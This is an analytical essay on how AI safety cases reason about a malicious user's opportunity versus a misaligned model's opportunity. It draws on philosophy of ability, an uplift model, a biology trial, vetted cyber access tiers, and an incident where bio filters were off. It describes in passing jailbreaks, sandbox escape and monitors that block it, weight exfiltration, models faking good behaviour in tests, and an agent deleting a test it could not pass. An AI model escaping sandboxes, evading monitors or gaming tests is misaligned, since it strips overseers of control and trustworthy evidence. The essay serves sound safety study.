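# Whose opportunity matters in arguments about AI misuse and AI misalignment

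## Misuse, misalignment and the idea of an opportunity

The claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) model "has no opportunity to do serious harm" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody who wants to use the model for harm can get hold of it, or can get it to give the answers that matter. It can also mean that even if the model set out to do damage, nothing within its reach would let it. Companies that build AI may rely on either claim when they argue that a system is safe, and either can be true while the other is false. The first could be false of a chatbot that anyone with an email address can use, even if the second is true because the chatbot is connected only to the user's screen. The second could be false of a model that is kept secret from the public but can rewrite the company's own software all day.

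The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code and commands. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Safeguards are measures developers take against harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its use or closing accounts. To show that its safeguards are enough, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Claims that a person or an AI lacks the opportunity to cause harm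 serve as premises in such arguments.

A thought experiment helps to distinguish the two claims. An expert safecracker, locked in a room with a telephone that can only receive calls, answers any question a caller asks. The safecracker cannot open a bank safe across town. But thieves who are standing in front of the safe and have the safecracker's phone number can open it, even if they know nothing about safes. They call, describe the dial, and follow the safecracker's instructions. The thieves have an opportunity that the safecracker lacks, so keeping the safecracker locked in the room does not protect the bank from them.

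### Two adversaries

AI developers already divide risks in a way that matches the two claims. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, means to avoid harms grave enough to hurt humanity as a whole. They group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to take actions that cause harm, against the intent of the developer. Their example is a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when it gives confident answers that survive human checking although it knows them to be wrong. In misuse the user is the adversary; in misalignment the AI is. (They also name mistakes, where a system does harm without realising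 it, and structural risks, where many parties interact badly and no single one is at fault. They set both aside.)

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They apply it to a model that training has left with something like an instinctive bias, to one that "honestly believes" a harmful act to be good, and to one that makes no attempt to hide what it is doing. A misaligned model therefore need not be a schemer. It is also useful to define misalignment as a model acting of its own accord in ways its developer did not intend, and misalignment risk as the risk of harm from this. For example, an AI agent that quietly deletes a test it could not pass has misbehaved even if nobody is worse off.

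In the story of the locked room, the thieves' telephone call represents misuse. The safecracker who answers may be docile and have no plans to rob the bank. The story would illustrate misalignment if the safecracker slipped out one night and robbed the bank alone.

Shah and colleagues grant that misuse and misalignment overlap, but they separate them because the two call for different countermeasures. They want to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, so they propose training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious users, restricting strong models to vetted groups, and guarding the weights against theft. For misalignment, they first want to train a model that does not pursue bad goals. In case that fails, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit and monitor what it does.

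The two programmes share a lot of vocabulary, which can cause confusion. Both include monitoring and limits on access, but "access restrictions", in the plan against misuse, limit who can use the model, while "access control", in the plan against misalignment, limits which systems the model can use. Someone who reads in a safety document that a developer has strict controls on access can't tell from that alone which kind the developer has.

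### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means to commit the crime, a motive for it, and the opportunity. Someone who owned the poison and hated the victim but spent the whole week at sea had no opportunity, so the detective rules them out. The detective always asks about a particular person. This is so obvious that it is easy to forget when people apply the same questions outside detective work.

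Recent reports on AI risk have borrowed the rule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) treats AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the suspects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). It judged that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

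Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, credit the three factors to METR and apply them both to a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative and to an insider (an employee or contractor) who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. They want developers to argue separately about each, using different evidence. The evidence on the model's opportunity includes the uses and permissions the company has given it, the systems that monitor it, and tests of whether those systems work. The evidence on the insider's opportunity includes the number of staff with each level of access, logs of what they do, and defences against social engineering.

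The model plays a different role in each half of this scheme. When the model is the suspect, its skill at programming or hacking is its own means. When the employee is the suspect, that skill is part of the employee's means, as a gun would be, so the evidence includes how much the model adds to what a person could do with publicly available models. The company may have only one model and one set of test scores, but it still has two suspects, and evidence that one of them had no opportunity doesn't clear the other.

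The two reports define opportunity slightly differently. METR's definition is about whether attempts could succeed, while Delaney and colleagues ask whether the model or insider could "get the chance to cause harm undetected". Suppose an AI agent could send a confidential file to an outside address, but only in full view of a monitor that would alert staff within the hour. The agent has an opportunity to send the file, but not to send it undetected. Which of these matters depends on the harm. Prompt detection is nearly as good as prevention if staff can reverse the damage, but not if the file contains the model's weights, because nobody can call back a copy once it has been sent. So one has to define the act with some care before asking whether anyone has an opportunity to do it.

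### Being able to, and being able to now

Philosophers have needed a theory of this for other reasons, mostly to do with free will. Whether a person could have done otherwise depends on what "could" means, and it has several meanings. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) quotes an example from Alfred Mele. Mele has not golfed for years but is able to golf. It is also true that he is not able to golf just now, because he is in an office too small to house a golf course.

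The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), first written by John Maier and since revised, uses the example of a trained tennis player. At the service line, with racquet and ball, she has what the entry calls the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. On one view, general ability comes first, and a specific ability is a general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. On another, which Maier put forward in 2015, specific ability comes first, and to have a general ability is to have the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. The dispute matters to metaphysicians, but it probably doesn't matter for judging whether someone is dangerous at a given time, since on either view the same thing separates the player with the racquet from the player without it.

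The safecracker has the general ability to open the bank's safe but lacks the specific ability. Before anyone gives them the combination, the thieves have the opportunity to open it, since they are in front of the safe with the whole night ahead of them, but they don't know how. J. L. Austin observed that we use "he can" sometimes to ascribe only an ability, sometimes only an opportunity, and sometimes both. Kittle illustrates the second use with the example that a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport, however hopeless that citizen may be with forms. Many philosophers have followed Austin in treating ability and opportunity as separate parts of a full power to act, and Kittle counts Anthony Kenny's 1975 discussion among those sympathetic to this view.

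Once the thieves have the number, they still cannot crack safes in general, but they can open this one by following instructions over the phone, which takes little more than a steady hand. Similarly, inexperienced programmers may be able to produce working malicious software with a model's help, even where the model cannot produce it by itself. This is a claim about what people can do, so tests of what the model can do alone will not settle it.

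Kadri Vihvelin draws the distinction slightly differently. According to Franklin's review of *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, she says that people have the narrow ability to do something if they have the skills and the physical and psychological capacity to use them. A wide ability also requires the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. An expert cyclist with two broken legs keeps her skill but loses the narrow ability to ride. If she is fit but there is no bicycle within hundreds of miles, she has the narrow ability but not the wide one. Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* adds that you can lose the wide ability to play the guitar because the only guitar is in a locked closet that nobody can open, or because a bully will tackle you if you reach for it.

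Vihvelin holds that narrow abilities depend only on what the agent is like in itself, given the laws of nature. Two people who were exact duplicates would therefore share all their narrow abilities, though they might differ in their wide ones. Such duplicates are hypothetical among people, but a developer can routinely run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights at once. Suppose one copy answers homework questions in a chat window and another holds the passwords to a data centre. They have the same narrow abilities, but the second could have an opportunity to shut down a company's computers that the first lacks. Naming a model is therefore not enough to identify something that has or lacks opportunities, because we also need to know where the model is running.

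### What a model can do if it tries

According to one prominent theory, the conditional theory of ability, someone is able to do a thing if she would do it if she tried. The theory has well-known problems as a complete account of human ability, but it adapts rather well to models. In the adapted version, a model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing that thing. "Trying" is shorthand for the output having that explanation, and using the word doesn't commit anyone to the view that a model has a will.

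One can test whether a model is trying in this thin sense by varying the question. If a model asked for 23 plus 34 is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" becomes "the sum of". A model instructed to reply 57 to every question also answers correctly, but it still says 57 when the numbers change, so something other than addition explains its answer. The correct reply was a coincidence and is no evidence that the model can add.

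The "some set of background conditions" in the definition includes the wording of the prompt, the way the software picks among likely next words, and any other programs around the model. A model that refuses a request in its usual wording but complies when the user finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusal training) had the ability all along. The developer had only made the conditions for using it rarer. But if a model can do something under some conditions, that doesn't mean anyone will ever encounter it under those conditions.

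We can separate the detective's questions about means, opportunity and motive fairly cleanly. An agent has the means to do something if there are conditions in which it succeeds when it tries. It has the opportunity if such conditions actually hold. Motive concerns whether it tries.

What a model can do depends partly on where we draw the line between the model and its surroundings. At the core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of word fragments and scores each candidate for the next one. The rest is software around that function: filters on what users send and receive, instructions that the developer inserts before the conversation starts, and programs that run the code the model writes. A filter limits what the model is able to do if we count it as part of the model, but limits only the opportunity if we count it as part of the surroundings. A sensible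 convention is to treat as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all the situations being compared. For a customer who uses the model through a website, the filter stays fixed, and the customer controls little except the wording of the prompt. A thief with a copy of the weights has no filter to deal with and can choose nearly every other condition as well. So "the model cannot give out this information" might be true in the customer's situation and false in the thief's, and two people who disagree about it may agree on all the facts.

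### Three blanks

Kittle defines an opportunity in terms of the ability it is an opportunity for. Kittle argues that every general ability comes with a set of circumstances in which we assess it. For example, "I can play tennis" normally means that I can play on a regulation court in decent weather, so being unable to play in a sandstorm doesn't make it false. An opportunity is any actual situation that matches those circumstances. If Dina has the ability to drive on narrow, icy roads, then a narrow, icy road in front of her is an opportunity to exercise it.

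Kittle's best case involves four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song by the band Orbital, Mary needs heavy metal of any kind, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can do it to anything with a tune. If all four are in a room with a pack each and a heavy metal record is playing, Mary and Margot have an opportunity to memorise a pack, but Marvin and Marty do not, even though they are in the same room at the same moment. If the record is changed to a string quartet, Mary loses her opportunity and Marty gains one. All four have an opportunity to shuffle the cards, whatever is playing.

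A claim that someone "has the opportunity" involves an agent, an act and circumstances. Roughly, an agent has an opportunity to do an act in given circumstances if those circumstances hold and the agent, trying to do the act in them, would succeed often enough. What counts as often enough depends on the act. Kittle notes that people demand a high success rate before they say that someone can walk, and a much lower one before they say that someone can hit a bull's-eye. The bar should presumably be lower still for harmful acts. A thief who gets into only one vault in fifty is still a problem for banks, because the thief can keep trying.

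"This model has no opportunity to do serious harm" does badly by this standard because it names a class of outcomes rather than an act and leaves out the circumstances. The model appears to be the agent, but if the speaker means misuse, the agent is an unnamed person and the model is part of the circumstances, like the telephone in the locked room. A complete claim about misuse might be that a member of the public with an ordinary account, using the website with its filters running, cannot get working instructions for building a certain weapon. A complete claim about misalignment might be that the model, running as a programming agent without a network connection in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems), cannot copy its weights to an outside computer. The two claims have different agents, acts and circumstances, so the same evidence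 is unlikely to support both.

Cutting the telephone line to the safecracker's room takes away the thieves' opportunity to open the safe. It also stops honest people who have forgotten their own combinations from calling for help. The safecracker's chance of getting out does not change. The safecracker loses only the chance to talk to anybody, which would matter if the harm in question were a lie told to a caller.

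Suppose the line stays and an operator vets callers by asking who they are and why they want to know. Honest customers keep their opportunity, with some inconvenience, while thieves lose theirs unless they can pass for customers. The safecracker's opportunity changes very little, because the safecracker can still mislead anyone who gets past the operator.

A stronger door would reduce the safecracker's opportunity to leave, but it would not affect the thieves who telephone for help. It might also stop a rival gang that planned to break in and carry the safecracker off. The equivalent crime with AI is stealing a model's weights, which is much worse than the equivalent of a telephone call because the gang can then question the model without going through an operator. Each of these measures improves security in the ordinary sense, but knowing only that security has improved doesn't tell us whose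 opportunity has been reduced, or what it was an opportunity to do.

### A lock that the prisoner can pick

So far we have assumed that the door keeps the safecracker in. But a safecracker is an expert on locks. Suppose the lock is an ordinary one that the safecracker can open in ten minutes with stiff wire from the telephone. Then the safecracker is in the room by choice, whereas an accountant locked in the same room would be a prisoner.

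On Vihvelin's account, as Franklin reports it, something is an obstacle to a person's doing an act only if she would have failed had she tried with that thing present. The same locked door is an obstacle to the accountant's leaving but not to the safecracker's. So a barrier removes an opportunity only from an agent that cannot get past it.

Vetting works the same way. Getting past the operator depends on how well a caller can lie, so the thieves' ignorance of safes makes no difference there. More generally, the ability to defeat a barrier can be quite different from the ability that makes an agent dangerous once past it. For example, a brilliant poisoner who knows nothing about locks will stay in a locked room. To judge whether a sandbox will contain a model, one needs to know how good the model is at escaping sandboxes, and its results in chemistry are of little use for that.

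So means and opportunity are less independent than the detective's list suggests. Delaney and colleagues say that safety arguments from missing means are the most likely to erode, because models become more capable, and that arguments from missing opportunity are strongest when developers regularly validate the controls with adversarial testing, since controls can fail or let someone get around them in unforeseen ways. This is correct but incomplete. If barriers are relative to ability, an argument from missing opportunity contains a premise about means and erodes along with it. A sandbox that held one model may fail to hold its successor, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. METR's definition already reflects this, since whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards depends partly on who is making it.

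Vihvelin's test for obstacles looks too narrow in one respect. Imagine a device in the room that watches the safecracker for signs of a plan to pick the lock, and releases a sleeping gas before the safecracker can reach for the wire. The safecracker never makes an attempt, so no attempt fails. Vihvelin accepts that such a device is not an obstacle, and the book's defence of free will relies on this. Franklin objects that something which makes it impossible for a person even to try seems a clear example of an obstacle, and that Vihvelin gives no argument to the contrary. Whatever one thinks about free will, Franklin must be right for safety purposes. If a monitor halts an AI agent whenever its written reasoning turns towards escape, and the monitor never misses, then the agent has no opportunity to escape. The rough definition must therefore also require that nothing in the circumstances prevents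 the agent from trying.

"In the circumstances" is an important restriction. A safecracker with scruples might also be unable to bring themselves to try, but they would not lack the opportunity. The lock can still be picked, the wire is still in the telephone, and only the safecracker's character keeps the money in the bank. A model that developers have successfully trained not to want to escape is in the same position if its sandbox has a hole in it. Someone watching the room from outside would see the safecracker stay inside every night whether the safecracker was unwilling to pick the lock or unable to, so they could not tell from that record which of the two they were relying on.

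## The malicious user's opportunity: access to a capable model

The thieves in the story had the safecracker's number, but they also needed the safecracker to answer and stay on the line until the safe was open, and they had to be at the safe with a steady hand. A person who wants to do serious harm with an AI model has similar needs. They have to reach a model capable enough to help, get answers that the developer has tried to block, and keep doing so for as long as the project takes without losing the account. They also have to supply everything the model does not, which usually means money, materials, practical skill and time.

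If a developer completely closes any one of the first three steps, the state of the others doesn't matter. But as with the locked door, a step is only closed to particular people. An identity check that stops a lone amateur may only slightly inconvenience an intelligence service. The fourth step is mostly outside the developer's control, and it complicates the analysis because the people best equipped to use dangerous advice tend to need it least.

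### What each level of access adds

Most people use a model through a chat window. The developer chooses the model, writes its system prompt, filters its inputs and outputs, and can log them.

A programming interface, or API, lets customers connect their own software to the model. They can write the model's standing instructions, automate thousands of requests, and attach tools that let the model act as their agent. For harms that depend on volume, such as attacking many networks at once, this kind of access may matter more than any single answer. But the model still runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, record them, and cut off users.

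Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer supplies. A model's refusals come from training, and further training can weaken them. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has to check the examples and the resulting model as well as the conversations.

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or downloaded from a company that releases them, can use the model without the developer's filters, logs and bans. The weights still carry the model's refusal training, but the new owner can change it. Weight security is therefore one of the restrictions on users, and its limits matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complains that Anthropic still treats theft by nation-states as beyond the scope of its precautions.

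Two people at the same level can still get very different answers if the developer has switched off some safeguards for one of them, as some developers now do.

### Sorting the users

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a fairly standard set of safeguards. The developer checks customers' identities, which makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers check each request and answer, and block those that look dangerous. The developer suspends and then bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst of them to the police. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, even buying jailbreaks on black markets if they are cheap enough for an amateur to afford, and retrains the model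 and the classifiers every 24 hours to resist the ones it has found.

Refusals and classifiers mostly judge the request, but a legitimate request and a malicious one can be worded identically. A company's security team may ask whether a flaw in its software lets an intruder in, and an intruder may ask the same thing. A model that sees only the request must either refuse the defender or help the attacker. One alternative is to check who is asking. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, April 2026) described OpenAI as moving in this direction, with less emphasis on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who got the most sensitive capabilities. At the time, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

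The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI's help page, individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which is for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and vulnerability research. Only businesses can apply for it, although a few individuals have access as an exception. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

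What approval unlocks depends on the model:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
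| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Even then, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding application the user must also switch it on. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks the organisation's security arrangements and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

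OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced the two tiers in August, measures how much they unlock. OpenAI gave its models advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

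Compliance rises only from 1.5% to 2.0% with Blue because Blue removes the filters around the model, while the model's own training still leads it to refuse the most aggressive requests. On requests of this kind, the filters added almost nothing to the ordinary model's refusals, but they may still matter a great deal against someone who has found a way past those refusals. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI trained many of the refusals away. The test measures how often a model complies, not how long a determined outsider would need to make the ordinary model comply.

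Vetting can fail if a trustworthy member loses control of an account, which is presumably why OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September. OpenAI also warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse, and it advises members to run them in sandboxes and review their actions. Because an identity check covers only the user, the company has to assess an agent's behavior separately.

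### Putting a price on getting past the safeguards

Most safeguards can be bypassed, so a developer needs to know whether bypassing them is hard enough. Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways to argue that misuse risk is tolerable. The first, which they call an inability safety case, is that the model isn't capable enough to be of much use to an attacker. The second, which the developer needs once the model is capable enough, relies on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work through an argument of the second kind in detail, measuring the difficulty of bypassing safeguards by how much time an attacker needs.

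The attacker in this argument has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The route is mostly unspecified, though pathogens come up in parts of the argument.

The developer starts by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the model's safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need, and a red team, a group paid to attack the system, tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give with no safeguards. This gives a curve for each team member that relates time spent on evasion to the number of requests answered.

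Most of the red team's rules are meant to make it stronger than the novice it represents. Its members are skilled, they earn more if they succeed, and they own no shares in the company. They may work on the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker would need answers in the order of the work. The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because a team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. When members would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty to their score. It sets the size of the penalty using another team that tries to get around the identity checks.

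Estimates of how hard safeguards are to evade depend on the skill of the red team. thezvi observes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. With a weaker team, Anthropic's safeguards would have looked harder to evade.

The next step turns effort into risk, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Uplift here is the extra harm to expect because the assistant is available. The expected harm per year is

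$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt lasting a time $t$ succeeds, and $f(t)$ describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer needs a version of $p$ for a world without the assistant ($p_{none}$), one for the assistant without safeguards ($p_{pre}$), and one for the assistant with them ($p_{post}$). The uplift is the risk under $p_{post}$ minus the risk under $p_{none}$. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains $p_{pre}$, which must be a slip.)

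Experts estimate $p_{none}$ and $p_{pre}$. The red team's results then give $p_{post}$, through the equation

$$p_{post}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{pre}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a number of requests, $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for all $r$ requests. In other words, the safeguards delay the attacker's progress but don't reduce it.

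As an invented example, suppose a novice makes three useful requests a day, so 60 requests take 20 days, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days. A novice facing safeguards then has the same chance of success after 60 days as one without them has after 20, say 2%. Suppose also that every novice gives up after exactly 60 days, and that the chance of success by then is 5% with an assistant that has no safeguards and 1% with no assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant adds four percentage points to a novice's chance of success, compared with one point when safeguards are in place. The safeguards therefore remove three quarters of the uplift, even though they make no request impossible.

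If evading the safeguards takes longer than the assistant saves, the uplift is best read as having fallen to about zero, because the novice is free to give up on the assistant and go back to a search engine. Taken literally, the equation also implies that the novice would be worse off than with no assistant, which can't be right for someone who has that option.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that works on any request. In their example, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, because novices who start with the jailbreak still have a long project ahead of them. They assume the developer needs one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, which would be soon enough. They chose the month arbitrarily, and the parameters are only examples. They say a month would be too slow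 if the jailbreak let people do large-scale harm within days.

I expect most of the disagreement to be about the assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of them are false, but maintain that a developer can set the numbers cautiously enough to compensate.

 

The model has a fixed number of independent attempts, but a widely shared jailbreak might well attract people who would otherwise never have tried. In the model, the assistant also affects risk only by saving time, and novices make the same requests as they would without safeguards. thezvi adds that if an attacker is stuck on one or two specific problems, a single good answer might provide most of the help, and a measure built around months of steady questioning would miss it. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

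Estimates of opportunity also depend on which attacker they assume. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of relaying almost 300,000 requests to its Claude models in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The alleged aim was to train a rival model, not to cause mass harm. But a ban that delays a lone novice by several days would barely disrupt an organisation operating on that scale, so an estimate made for novices does not apply to it.

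Two steps in the safety case about malicious users concern the model itself. The red team's results are a fair guide only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, so Clymer and colleagues have to argue that it isn't faking good behaviour. They also set aside rare misaligned behaviour partly on the grounds that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself.

### What a model adds in the laboratory

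Using the uplift model requires an estimate of how much an unprotected assistant improves a novice's chances. For biology, the best public evidence on hands-on work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

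Together, the five tasks served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

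Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

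The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but few in either group did. For the main outcome, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. The trial does make it hard to believe that those models turned most beginners into competent virologists. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

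*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The most likely reason for the difference is that hands-on work also requires dexterity and judgement that are hard to learn from text, though the two studies differ in other ways too. Computer crime has a much smaller bottleneck of this kind, or none, because both the advice and the attack consist of code. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI lets attackers work faster and more widely, with fewer resources, at every stage of an attack. A modest result in a biology laboratory is therefore weak evidence about uplift for hackers.

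The trial provides almost no evidence about access, because the researchers supplied it. They chose models with the safety classifiers disabled, and provided the accounts, the laboratory and the materials. No participant had to pass an identity check or worry about a ban. Hong and colleagues measured what people could do with an opportunity that a malicious stranger would have had to obtain. If the models had added nothing, access to them would hardly have mattered. But that would be an argument from inability, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

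### Filters that were not running

A developer can measure its safeguards carefully and still be wrong about where they are switched on. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in its section on known types of chemical and biological weapons, lists real-time classifiers among the protections for its more capable models, but at the time those classifiers were not running on one large body of traffic.

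The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports what Anthropic disclosed on 14 August in its next risk report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, figures that thezvi also gives from the report. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated people Anthropic worries about.

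The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. The problem therefore couldn't be noticed in the ordinary way. In the uplift model, evasion took these users no effort. Clymer and colleagues include a premise that safeguards will stay in place, and support it with the developer's own procedures and the unlikelihood that an outsider could remove them. In this case, the internal setting disabled the safeguards without any outsider having to remove them.

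Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as innocent uses.

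This is decent evidence that little or no harm resulted, provided that Sonnet 5 missed nothing important. But the contractors still had an opportunity for eleven months, even though most of them presumably didn't know about it and had no wish to use it. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, which is reassuring only if serious help takes a long conversation. It also concedes that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely, and it has revised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low.

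The Next Web reports a smaller failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic had withheld this model from general release. It learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

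In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the contractors' missing filters.

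## The model's opportunity: what it can act on

The missing filters on the contractors' platforms changed what people could get out of Anthropic's models, but not what the models could do by themselves. Whether a model explains a dangerous procedure or refuses to, it is writing text in the same window for the same reader. What a model could do by itself depends on factors such as which files it can change, which programs it can run, which passwords it has come across, and who acts on what it writes.

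AI researchers call these affordances. The word comes from the psychology of perception, where it raised several of the same problems.

### From stools to internet connections

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" and gave his fullest account of it in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). The affordances of an environment are what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, firm surface at knee height affords sitting. But a stool that reaches an adult's knee may reach a toddler's chest, so the toddler can hold on to it but not sit on it. The surface of a pond will support an insect, but a horse would sink and could drown. So we can't list a pond's affordances without saying which animal they are for, just as Kittle's four card memorisers had different opportunities in the same room.

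Gibson also held that an affordance exists whether or not the animal notices or needs it. Designers later adopted the word, and in 1991 William Gaver, who studied how people use computers, pointed out that affordances can be hidden or false. For example, a door without a handle in a panelled wall is a hidden affordance, and a handle painted on a wall with no door is a false one.

The word "affordance" reached AI auditing in 2023 through *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The paper traces the chain of causes that leads to an AI system's effects on the world, so that auditors can see where to intervene. The summary on Apollo's *All Science Papers* page describes affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system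 has available, such as internet access. According to Apollo's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances define which capabilities a system "has the opportunity to express" in its current situation. A model that is good at finding flaws in websites keeps that skill when it is disconnected from the network, much as Mele is still able to golf while sitting in his office.

One of their main recommendations is therefore that auditors examine any proposal to change a system's affordances, as well as new systems, because a model can suddenly become more dangerous without further training.

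Their list of ways to constrain affordances includes guardrails, staged deployment, prompt filtering, safety requirements for releasing weights, and effective security. Several of these mostly restrict people. Grouping them with restrictions on the model makes sense for an auditor who wants fewer harmful effects of every kind, since the effects are the same whoever wanted them. But a developer who has "limited the system's affordances" may then have limited the model, its users, or both.

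*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes a system's components and design as affordances, but code execution as a capability. Calling code execution an affordance is more useful here, because a model that writes excellent code may not have a computer to run it on.

### One coding agent in its surroundings

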